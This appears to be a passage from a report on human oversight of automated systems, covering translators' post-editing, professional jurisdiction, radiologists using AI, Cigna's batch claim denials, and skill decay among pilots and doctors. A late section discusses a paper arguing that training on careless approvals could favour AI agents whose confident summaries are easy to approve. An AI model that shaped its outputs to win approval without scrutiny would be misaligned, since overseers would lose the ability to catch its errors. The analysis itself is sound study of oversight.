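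The economist Andrew Friedman thought that Braverman had mistaken one style of management for all of it. In *Industry and Labour* (1977), he contrasted direct control, which is roughly Taylor's method, with "responsible autonomy", where managers give workers status and discretion and count on them to use it for the firm's benefit. Close control is expensive, and it fails when something happens that the instructions don't cover. Checking seems an especially good case for autonomy, because an employer who could list every error in advance could have software look for them, and the human checker is there for the errors nobody listed. But the employer has this reason to grant autonomy only if the errors hurt the employer. If they harm customers who never find out the source, the checker's discretion is just a cost. Friedman also expected firms to give autonomy mainly to the workers they most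 needed to keep and to control the rest directly, a group that would include agency raters.

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist, found that automation could demand more understanding from workers. In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she described operators in pulp and paper mills who had judged the pulp by its look and feel. After computerisation, they sat in control rooms and had to use numbers on a screen to work out what was happening in the vats. Zuboff called this "intellective" skill, and many operators found it harder than the old kind. Similarly, someone who oversees an AI system may need to understand the work better than someone who did it by hand. However, Zuboff also found managers who were reluctant to share knowledge and authority with the operators, and employers may not pay more when a job needs more skill.

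### Translators who became post-editors

In post-editing, a machine translates a text and a person corrects it. Translation is a good test of the theory because many translators now check the kind of text they used to write, and both jobs have market rates. In late 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association of translators for *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026). More of them agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting towards post-editing.

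Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, asked freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland what they charged in 2023 and 2024. These are the average rates that agencies paid in Belgium, with the number of respondents in brackets:

| Service | Per word of the source text | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | €0.10 (90) | €35.40 (5) |
| Post-editing | €0.06 (40) | €33.04 (7) |
| Revision of another person's translation | €0.03 (31) | €37.94 (38) |

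Post-editing pays 40% less per word than translation but only 7% less per hour. The hourly figures come from a handful of people, so the 7% could easily be wrong. Together, the two sets of rates imply that translation takes about 10 seconds per word and post-editing about 6.5. Agencies seem to be paying the same people for less time per word, rather than hiring cheaper people as Braverman would expect.

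Freelancers would rather charge by the hour for post-editing, but agencies mostly pay by the word, so the translator bears the risk of a bad machine draft. If a draft needs the full 10 seconds per word, the translator's income falls to about €21 an hour. In Switzerland, where direct clients are more important, hourly rates for post-editing are about the same as for revision, around 90 francs, so checking a machine's work is not inherently low-paid.

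A translator paid 40% less per word has to work 67% faster to earn as much per hour. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023), the largest field study of post-editing speed, used an agency's records of 90 million words, 879 translators and 11 language pairs. Post-editing was usually faster, but not always, and speeds varied widely, so a flat discount will overpay translators for some texts and underpay them for others.

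Pointing the checker to likely errors does not reliably save time either. In *QE4PE* (2025), professional post-editors corrected machine translations with and without highlights on suspect words. Highlights sped up those working into Italian but made little difference for those working into Dutch. On biomedical texts, two thirds of those who had used highlights were slower with them than without, some taking twice as long. The round without highlights came later, so practice may explain part of that gap.

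Who checks a machine draft also affects how much of it gets changed. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared how two groups corrected machine translations of specialised texts: people from the translation field, including students and teachers, and experts in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The translators made about 8 edits per 100 words, and the experts made over 10 more. The study suggests that translators made fewer because they tend to follow established post-editing guidelines, which generally call for leaving acceptable output alone. The experts may also have spotted sentences that read well but were wrong for the subject. The number of edits isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, since some of the experts' changes may have been unnecessary.

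Many translators are thinking of leaving the profession. Girletti and Lefer cite the 2025 European Language Industry Survey, in which 23% of freelancers were considering leaving. Among freelancers with under two years' experience, the share who saw translation as a viable long-term career fell from 69% to 41% in a year. In a Quebec survey, 29% of respondents said they were thinking of leaving because of AI, and another 18% were undecided. These surveys record intentions and miss people who have already left. The number of freelancers answering the European survey fell by 29% between 2024 and 2025, perhaps partly because some of the unhappiest had left.

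It is less clear that post-editing itself drives translators out of the profession. *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life* (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 381 members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI) in 2024. Those who did more post-editing felt that the work used less of their skill, and they reported less control and less fair pay. Translators who are short of other work may also accept more post-editing, so the cause could run either way. Enjoyment of post-editing did not predict whether respondents planned to stay, and 66% intended to remain for at least five years. Those considering another career mostly blamed low rates and a lack of work. The institute's own summary (ITI, 2026) emphasises that translators with unclear rates and little say in how their work was organised were more likely to consider leaving.

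Senior members of the institute were less willing to take post-editing work, which fits Braverman's account. On a five-point scale of willingness, fellows, the highest grade, averaged 1.97 and affiliates 3.00. Willingness began to fall after about ten years in the profession. An agency that offers everyone the same terms may therefore end up with less experienced checkers without choosing to. It may also run short of new checkers. Of the 48 Quebec respondents who could supervise student placements, nearly half had become less willing or unwilling to do so because of AI.

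About half of what Braverman predicted has happened in translation. The work has moved from writing to checking, the price per word has dropped, and many of the most experienced translators avoid the checking work. But agencies still hire trained translators, at hourly rates that look close to the old ones. The expensive end of the market also seems to have changed less. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) cites interviews with high-end specialists who used far less machine translation and post-editing than the interviewers had expected.

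### What the theory predicts for AI oversight

If Braverman is right, employers will divide AI oversight as they divided production. A large, low-paid group will screen outputs against written guidelines, and a small, well-paid group will write the guidelines and decide the cases passed up to it. The experts will see a shrinking share of the cases, and the screeners' hourly pay will fall behind that of the profession that used to do the work. Employers will also try to automate the screening. This has begun in translation, where *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) tests language models as the post-editors.

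Hourly pay is a better test than pay per item, because lower pay per item may only mean that the work goes faster. It would count against the theory if checkers' hourly pay rose without a cut in their time per case, or if employers replaced junior checkers with senior ones. Anthropic's shift towards senior hires is ambiguous evidence, because the Babbage principle can explain it equally well. If agents do the routine work for less than any junior would, the company only needs to pay for expert hours.

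To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know which cases the senior people look at. If they see only what software or a junior has flagged, the company has divided the work as Babbage described, and an error in the routine part can pass without a qualified person seeing it. If they also regularly examine unflagged outputs, the company is paying expert wages for work that looks routine, which Babbage's manufacturer would have considered a waste.

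## Professional jurisdiction: which occupation controls the checking

Employers can split up skilled work as Braverman described only where no occupation can stop them. A hospital would save money if a clerk signed off its head scans, but law and custom reserve that work for clinicians with the right licence. The American sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), used the term *jurisdiction* for an occupation's recognised claim to control a kind of work.

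Abbott compared professions in England, France and the United States over two centuries, whereas most earlier writers had studied one profession at a time. He treated professions as rivals in a single system, where one group's gain is usually another's loss. In the mid-nineteenth century, for example, unhappy Americans went to a clergyman for help. Neurologists and then psychiatrists redescribed their unhappiness as a disorder of the nerves or the mind and took over from the clergy.

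### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

Abbott divides professional work into three acts. In *diagnosis*, the professional sorts a client's problem into a category the profession recognises. In *treatment*, they prescribe what to do about it. *Inference* is the reasoning from diagnosis to treatment when the link isn't obvious. For example, a radiologist classifies a bright patch on a head scan as a possible bleed, considers the patient's age, symptoms and medication, and recommends surgery or a second scan.

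Inference, the reasoning that leads from diagnosis to treatment, does the most to protect a profession's jurisdiction. If the treatment follows automatically from the diagnosis, an outsider can write the rule down and give the work to a lower-paid worker or a machine. But a profession is also vulnerable if its reasoning is so obscure that nobody can tell whether it works.

Professions also depend on abstract knowledge, the theory behind their practice. Abbott thought this distinguished them from other skilled trades, because a group with a good theory can redefine old problems and claim new ones. Psychiatrists could take over the treatment of unhappiness because they had a general account of the mind that covered it.

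An occupation presses its claim to a task before lawmakers and courts, before the public, and in the workplace, and the results can differ between them. For example, the law may give a task to doctors while experienced nurses do much of it on a busy ward. These contests end in several kinds of settlement. The table lists four, with possible equivalents in AI oversight.

| Settlement | What it means | Older example | Possible version in AI oversight |
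|---|---|---|---|
| Full | One occupation controls the work and can exclude others | Surgeons and operations | Only a radiologist may approve an AI tool's reading |
| Subordinate | One occupation does part of the work under another's direction | Nurses and doctors | Screeners check outputs against rules that engineers wrote |
| Divided | Two occupations split the work between them | Architects and structural engineers | Doctors check cases; auditors check the tool's error rate |
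| Advisory | One occupation may comment on work that another controls | Clergy advising on medical care | An AI governance officer advises the loan department |

A new technology reopens these settlements when it creates tasks that nobody owns yet or turns difficult inference into routine work. A hospital that buys software to read scans needs someone to decide whether the software is working. The radiologists, the hospital's engineers, its quality managers or the software's vendor could claim that job.

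### Who could claim AI oversight

Article 26 of the AI Act doesn't say which occupation overseers should come from, so it leaves the contest open.

Existing professions have a good claim to check individual cases, because spotting an error usually takes knowledge of the subject. Their claim to check the system as a whole is weaker. A radiologist who notices that the software missed a bleed can't tell from that case whether it misses one in a hundred or one in twenty.

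A new occupation of AI overseers could specialise in that second question. Its members would need abstract knowledge of how AI systems fail, applicable in hospitals and banks alike, such as how to measure an error rate when errors are rare or how to notice that a tool has got worse since launch. Much of this knowledge already exists in statistics, engineering and psychology. But mastering it doesn't enable someone to tell whether a particular scan shows a bleed.

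Dividing control between the two occupations therefore looks more workable than giving either one full control. One weakness is that auditors can only count the errors that the people checking cases recognise and record. If radiologists overrule the software without recording it, the auditors may conclude that the software is performing well.

Checking could also become subordinate work, as it largely has for GlobalLogic's raters, who follow guidelines that others wrote. Engineers can argue that AI errors are software faults and that the people who can fix them should direct the search for them. This argument is persuasive for code, where a test can often show whether the program works, but much less so for a medical claim or an asylum application. Managers can argue that oversight is a matter of procedure, but if they win control of it, the people who decide what counts as an error may be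 those whose budgets suffer when someone finds one.

### Certificates in AI governance

Professional bodies have begun to claim the work of checking AI by issuing certificates. The International Association of Privacy Professionals launched its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate in 2024. Candidates sit an exam of 100 multiple-choice questions on how AI works, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how to govern its development and use. They need no particular degree or work experience, but holders must complete continuing education. In 2025 ISACA, an association of IT auditors, launched a certificate in AI auditing that is open only to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification.

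Both associations represent occupations that predate the current AI boom and are extending their jurisdiction, as Abbott would have predicted. So the new occupation may become a branch of privacy compliance or IT audit. Neither certificate requires candidates to find errors in a running system or to know the field, such as medicine or lending, where they might oversee one, so holders are better prepared to write an oversight policy than to carry one out.

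A certificate gives an occupation a much weaker claim to the work than a licence does. A hospital that lets an unlicensed person practise medicine breaks the law, but the AI Act reserves no oversight task for certificate holders. Employers may prefer them when hiring, or may decide that their existing staff are adequate.

### How radiologists handle AI advice

Radiologists have about as secure a jurisdiction as any overseers of AI, so they show what full control of the checking achieves. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in a large American hospital who used AI tools to look for breast cancer and lung cancer and to estimate the age of children's bones. In all three departments, the tools often contradicted the doctor's first judgment without giving reasons, which left the doctors less certain.

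Only the lung specialists regularly used the AI's results in their final decisions. They had developed ways to check those results, comparing what the tool had marked with what they knew and could see. Doctors in the other two departments did not do this and generally did not use the results. All three groups belonged to the same profession and had the same right to overrule the software, so jurisdiction can't explain the difference. Doctors who disregard a tool avoid its mistakes but also miss the tumours it would have found for them.

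In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct such mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to both. In Abbott's terms, they recommended a divided settlement over an advisory one.

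Both studies used tools that are now old. Newer evidence comes from breast screening, where hospitals have changed both the software and the routine around it. In Germany, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed about 460,000 women whose radiologists could choose whether to use an AI system. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the system prompted them to look again. The radiologists accepted the suggestion in 1,077 of 3,959 cases (27%), and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer.

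In that part of the routine, the software checked the radiologist's work. The radiologist formed a view first and still made the decision, but the system selected which decisions got a second look. Cancer detection was 17.6% higher in the AI group. Because radiologists chose when to use the system, some of that gap may reflect differences between the groups that the researchers could not fully adjust for.

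The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read every Swedish mammogram. In the AI group, the software sent most low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed that cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it).

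Radiologists in both countries kept the final decision, but software now directs some of their attention, and in Sweden it determines how many of them read each image. The trial's evidence suggests that the change did not harm patients. A profession can evidently give up some control over its work and still check well, as long as the remaining doctor has time to read the image.

### The Cigna claims reviews

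American health insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses payment on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with the news service The Capitol Forum into how one of the largest insurers handled these reviews.

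Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. A system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") compared each claim with the list and flagged any mismatch for denial. According to former employees, medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

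Altogether, that is 100 hours of doctors' time:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours.

In early 2022, Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, a request to approve treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by the campaign group PNHP. Debby Day, a former medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that four minutes was too short to do a good job. Prior authorisations are probably harder than the claims in PxDx, but at four minutes each, 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours. A doctor works about 350 hours in two months, so reviewing the claims in that time would have required about 57 doctors, instead of less than a third of one doctor's time.

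The cost of those doctors helps explain the design. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened it and a doctor reviewed it. They said Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list. It expected the change to lead to 17,800 refused claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refused claim. On these figures, Cigna would have lost money by refusing the same claims after a full review.

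Cigna denied Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, coverage for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one generally requires a test. An outside reviewer read his record and overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials, so appeals would reverse at most one denial in twenty even if they all succeeded.

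Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings and that doctors did not reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

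Cigna also has a reasonable point that if experts have already worked out which illnesses justify a test, a doctor may add little by working it out again for every claim. In Abbott's terms, the experts who wrote the policies did the inference once for everybody, and the software applied the result. The reporting does not establish how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. But this defence cannot explain why the doctors were there. Neither a list nor a doctor who never opens the file can take account of a patient's unusual circumstances.

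The law gave the doctors full jurisdiction, but if the former employees are right, the doctors had neither the time nor the information to disagree with the software.

### The state of the litigation

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The main ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified terms in their insurance plans that entitled them to the treatments. It also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs from the remaining claims.

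The court allowed a claim to proceed for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run a plan in its members' interests. The patients alleged that their plans promised decisions by a medical director. Cigna replied that it had kept this promise because doctors did use the system. The court held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. At this stage, a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the judge has not found that Cigna's doctors behaved this way. The ruling still matters for other oversight jobs because it treats a promised human decision as requiring more than a human signature.

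If the patients win on this claim, the court could order Cigna to change how it handles insurance claims. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers were questioning its staff, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to argue from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether the case can go ahead on behalf of all affected patients. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

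### Laws that reserve the decision for clinicians

California responded with a law that its supporters called the Physicians Make Decisions Act. The California Medical Association, which represents the state's doctors, sponsored it (*CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere*, 2024). In Abbott's terms, a profession was defending its jurisdiction before lawmakers. But doctors' interests are not uniform. The act protects a treating doctor's recommendation from an insurer's software by requiring another doctor, paid by the insurer, to make the decision.

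California already allowed only a doctor or another competent, licensed clinician to refuse authorisation on grounds of medical necessity. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) adds that software may not itself deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. The clinician must decide by reviewing the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The rule covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system isn't an algorithm. It also covers reviews after treatment, which is when Cigna used PxDx.

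Arizona's law took effect on 1 July 2026, according to a summary by the Arizona Legislature (2025). It requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Pluribus News' *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials* lists Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas among the other states that passed limits in 2025, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists seven more laws from 2026. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* describes a Washington State law that allows only licensed clinicians to issue medical denials and prohibits using AI as the sole means of refusing care.

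These rules differ in how well they would stop a doctor from merely signing denials. The table applies them to a doctor who approves denials in batches without opening the files and to one who opens each file for twenty seconds.

| Requirement | Batch approval, files closed | Twenty seconds per file |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed clinician decides (California, Washington) | Open to dispute, since a doctor signs | Met on paper |
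| AI is not the sole means of denial (Washington) | Open to dispute, for the same reason | Met on paper |
| Individual review of each denial (Arizona) | Broken | Met on paper |
| Review of history and circumstances (California) | Broken wherever the history is relevant | Depends on what the doctor read |
| Independent medical judgment (Arizona) | Very hard to defend | Hard to prove either way |

The California and Arizona laws therefore require more than a doctor's signature, and an insurer that followed them could not run PxDx as the former employees described it. But neither law's review rule sets a minimum time per case, and a hurried doctor who opens the file may defer to the software as often as one who does not.

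A minimum review time would be easy to enforce, but a doctor could get around it by waiting for the timer to run out. It might still help patients. If a careful review costs more than the $135 Cigna expected to save on each nerve test, the insurer saves money by paying the claim, even if its doctors would have agreed with every denial. Some of the patients who benefit would have had unnecessary tests, and other members would pay for those tests through their premiums.

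Inspectors could learn more from records of which files doctors opened, how long they spent and how often they overruled the software. California requires insurers to open their tools to audit, and its regulator can fine those that break the rules. Maryland monitors results instead. According to RISE, insurers must report the number of adverse decisions to the state every quarter, and the insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase. Those reports could reveal a new entry on a list like Cigna's within months, but not a system that had been refusing valid claims at a steady rate for years.

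State laws also leave out many patients. Large American employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process claims, and federal law largely exempts such plans from state insurance rules. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes how this exemption and narrow federal remedies leave patients with little recourse against automated denials. A bill in Congress would go further than most states. According to Skeete's *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, it would forbid reviewers to presume that an AI's output is valid and require insurers to disclose the reviewer's credentials. Skeete's summary includes no limit on how many denials an insurer may ask one reviewer to decide in a day.

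## Training and the loss of the skill to check

A law can require an insurer's doctor to use independent judgment, but patients benefit only if the doctor can still judge a case without the software. People acquire that ability by working through cases themselves, and automation removes many of those cases. Braverman wrote about employers who remove skill from jobs, but people can also lose a skill, or never gain it, in a well-paid job with full authority.

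### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how operators lose their skill in automated industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the system and takes over when it fails. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so someone who has watched screens for years may have only a beginner's skill when they take over. They will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also need more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

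Operators' knowledge of how the plant works also fades, because people easily recall only what they use often. They build this knowledge by trying things and seeing the results, and Bainbridge doubted that they would retain classroom teaching without practical exercises. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have.

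Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have time to do that.

An overseer may therefore miss an error for three different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

| Problem | How to recognise it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
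| The skill has decayed | The overseer once did the task well unaided and now cannot, even with plenty of time | Regular practice without the automation |
| The overseer never acquired the skill | They have never done the task well unaided | Supervised work on real cases before they start overseeing |
| The overseer has the skill but does not use it | They do well in an unhurried test and badly on the job | More time, fewer cases, or work that holds their attention |

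Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. An employer who sees few failures will probably want to spend less on it.

### Which skills airline pilots kept

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew with the automation on, then with parts of it off.

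The pilots could still steer the aircraft. On arrival, they kept to their course almost perfectly with or without the autopilot. They missed speed and altitude targets somewhat more often when flying by hand, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, and only one of the 16 made no significant errors. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the published minimum altitude.

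The researchers also introduced faults and secretly disabled the warnings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter, which was working. Twelve pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. These were the five who had not checked the other altimeter and seven of the 11 who had, though some of those seven may have looked too late. An overseer of AI could fail in the same way, by sensing that an output is odd but not finding out what is wrong in time to act.

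Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they inferred the decay from the pilots' accounts of strong initial training and little recent practice. A 1971 experiment they cite tested decay more directly. Pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skill but became much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

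Attention seems to matter as well. The researchers asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30% of the variation. Pilots may lose their navigation skills when they stop following the flight, but those who daydream may also navigate badly for other reasons.

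### The colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The software switched on automatically some days and switched off automatically on others.

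*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

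Three months is a short time to lose skills built over 28 years, even though the result looks like skill decay. The doctors also kept practicing, doing only 18% fewer unaided procedures in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which would mean that they still had the skill but didn't fully use it. To rule out other trends, they also argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time, which counts against decay too.

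The drop may not be due to AI at all. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and that the extra workload could explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which freed the clinics to take diagnostic patients from the waiting list. If so, the doctors were seeing a different mix of patients and may not have been much busier. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations. The clinics with the highest detection rates before AI also had the largest drops, as one would expect if their early figures were partly due to luck.

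The figures for procedures with AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, more than without AI in the same months but less than the 28.4% before the clinics had AI. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, had found that AI raises detection by about eight points. If the doctors had become worse only at unaided work, detection with AI should have exceeded 28.4%. Something else, such as a different mix of patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already got worse.

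*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills after using AI, but a Japanese study had a contrary result. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre with AI in half of its examination rooms for three years and compared 4,712 matched patients. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived maintained a higher rate in unaided procedures, and the weaker ones stayed about the same.

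A letter in response, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that in the Japanese data, doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, where the cancer rate was more than double. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But if both groups of patients had equally many cancers, doctors using AI must have missed more than half of them. It seems more likely that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, despite the matching.

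Together, the two studies leave it open whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at unaided detection. Hospitals would also struggle to notice such a change in one doctor. The Polish doctors averaged about 40 unaided procedures per period, and over 40 procedures chance alone typically moves a detection rate of 28.4% by

√(0.284 × 0.716 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.07,

or seven percentage points, more than the whole drop.

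### Learning a skill with AI help

Experienced doctors and pilots had the skill to begin with. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial on people who were still learning. In the trial, 52 programmers worked on two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could ask a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding bugs and understanding the library's main ideas.

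The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill that someone who checks AI-written code needs most. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

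Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four who pasted in its code averaged 39%, and the four who repeatedly asked it to fix or verify their code averaged 24%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may just have been more curious.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller effect in a larger sample. In the better controlled of their two experiments with fractions, 585 people practised with or without a chatbot and then solved three problems alone. Those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for the rest. People who said they had mostly asked it for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved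 76%. Those who had asked for answers were also more likely to skip problems. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions, so some of these participants had probably stopped trying. They faced no penalty for skipping, whereas an overseer who gives up on a difficult case may be risking their job.

A study using logic puzzles found weaker differences between groups. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 124 people to receive no help, cheap help or expensive help from a simulated AI that was always right. When they later worked without help, all three groups were equally accurate, but people from the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had help. People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help tended to improve more,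 while how often they asked was not clearly related to improvement.

All three experiments lasted about an hour or less, so they can't show what happens to a junior employee over two years. But they do suggest that Bainbridge's worry about the next generation applies to AI, and that people learn less when the machine does the part of the work they would have learned from.

### The argument that AI agents wear down their overseers

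In August 2026, two researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the research institute Data & Society applied Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs as follows:

1. Agents produce plans and actions faster than people can review them and keep asking for approval, so users start approving without looking closely.
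2. Users do less of the work themselves. They lose practice, and they lose track of what the agent is doing.
3. They therefore become worse at spotting errors and approve more of them.
4. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, training will favour agents whose plans are easy to approve, such as those that write short, confident summaries. This weakens oversight further.

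The paper reviews existing research and makes a proposal, but reports no new experiment. The evidence for the first step is fairly direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. That research shows people taking shortcuts, but doesn't establish that they used to check more carefully.

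The paper's evidence for the loss of skill comes largely from studies of people who used AI for their own tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Confirming the claim about overseers would require testing the same people before and after months of supervising agents, and the paper presents no such test. It calls the training loop "potential". It also mentions that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and takes this as a reason not to count on human feedback to correct models. But this shift would also weaken the loop, since careless human approvals would have less influence on training.

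The slogan from Mitchell and colleagues also goes further than the evidence. In the experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Wu and colleagues, people who kept thinking for themselves tended to learn more, and the pilots who paid attention navigated better. Careful checking may itself be practice, in which case the harm comes from approving work without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that agents make careful checking impossible, which is true of some jobs. Engineers at Anthropic, for instance, cannot read most of what their agents write.

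They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is still going on. This difference is real, but the Japanese doctors kept up their unaided detection for three years, so some experts can evidently work alongside AI for that long without getting worse.

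### Skills that no longer matter

Perhaps some of these losses don't matter. Few people now need to do long division by hand, and a pilot whose flight computer never failed wouldn't need the older way of navigating. Shen and Tamkin partly agree. They expect remembering exact code syntax to matter less, and they left code writing out of their quiz.

But the skills that suffered most in these studies were the ones an overseer needs. The pilots could still steer, a task autopilots do well, but at least half had trouble handling a faulty instrument. The programmers who used AI fell furthest behind in finding bugs. Even a hospital that never planned to switch off its AI would need doctors who could tell when it had missed something.

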